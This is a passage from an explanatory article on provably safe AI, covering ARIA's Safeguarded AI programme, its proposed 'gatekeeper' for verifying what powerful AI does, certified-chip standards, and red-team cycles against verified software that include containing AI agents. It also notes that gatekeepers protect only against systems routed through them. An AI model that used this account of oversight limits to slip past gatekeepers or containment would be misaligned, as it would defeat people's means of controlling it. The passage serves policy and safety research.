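Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified tools but argues that this can't replace work on the safety of general AI systems. A developer who offered only such tools would lose to competitors offering general AI. The commenter who asked about human psychology also requested an estimate of how much economically valuable work a system could do if people used it only where they could verify the result. Without such an estimate, the fifth premise is hard to assess.

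Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the costs should fall because specifications and verification methods are reusable, whereas a developer has to repeat a thorough set of tests for each new AI system. They also hope that countries will accept one another's proofs as they accept inspections under nuclear treaties. Tegmark and Omohundro rely more on compulsion, through a global standard for chips that run only certified programs. But this standard would not affect chips and models people already have. Omohundro concedes that a capable open model can run on a 90-dollar computer, and expects major change only after large AI-powered attacks begin.

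### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA has put much of this argument into practice with a £59 million research programme, which Dalrymple originally directed. According to Ammann, the first plan in early 2024 was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

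The programme had three parts: tools for writing models and checking proofs, machine learning to produce AI systems that could use those tools, and applications. ARIA lists 22 funded projects on the underlying theory, including one led by Vanessa Kosoy, whose infra-Bayesian work addresses learners for which none of the hypotheses they consider is true. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, April 2025) reported that nine teams would work on applications.

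The machine-learning part never got past its preparatory phase. ARIA had offered a single £18 million grant, with applications due on 1 October 2025, but cancelled it and moved the money to the tools. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he would probably have selected no one. The latest AI models had exceeded his expectations, and he thought many of the abilities the grant was meant to develop would soon exist without it.

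It then dropped the planned second phase of applications in physical systems such as energy networks, though existing projects could finish. ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, attributes this to rapid progress, which had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper protects people only from AI systems that have to go through it. In a May 2026 plan, Ammann also judges timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, and aims instead to make society more resilient. Rapid AI progress therefore weakened the fifth premise, although it strengthened the third.

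Ammann had by then replaced Dalrymple, who became a technical adviser. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, Dalrymple has since turned to a different approach to alignment. *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions* reports his growing hope that some existing AI systems are already aligned well enough for their further reflection and improvement to go well. The 2024 paper's lead author thus now sees promise in an approach without proofs, though his change of mind doesn't refute any of the five premises.

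By December 2026, the programme had funded the theory and was still building its open-source tools. One applications team had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the process, and begun working with companies. The programme's page describes no AI system in use under a quantitative guarantee.

ARIA has committed £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The call for proposals warns that a specification may be incomplete, that a description of the threat may omit real attacks, and that assumptions may fail in deployment. ARIA therefore plans to have an independent team attack the verified software. In each eight-week cycle, the builders spend six weeks writing and proving their software, the attackers spend a week trying to break it, and the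 builders spend the last week studying the results and choosing a new target. The cycles are due to end in November 2027.
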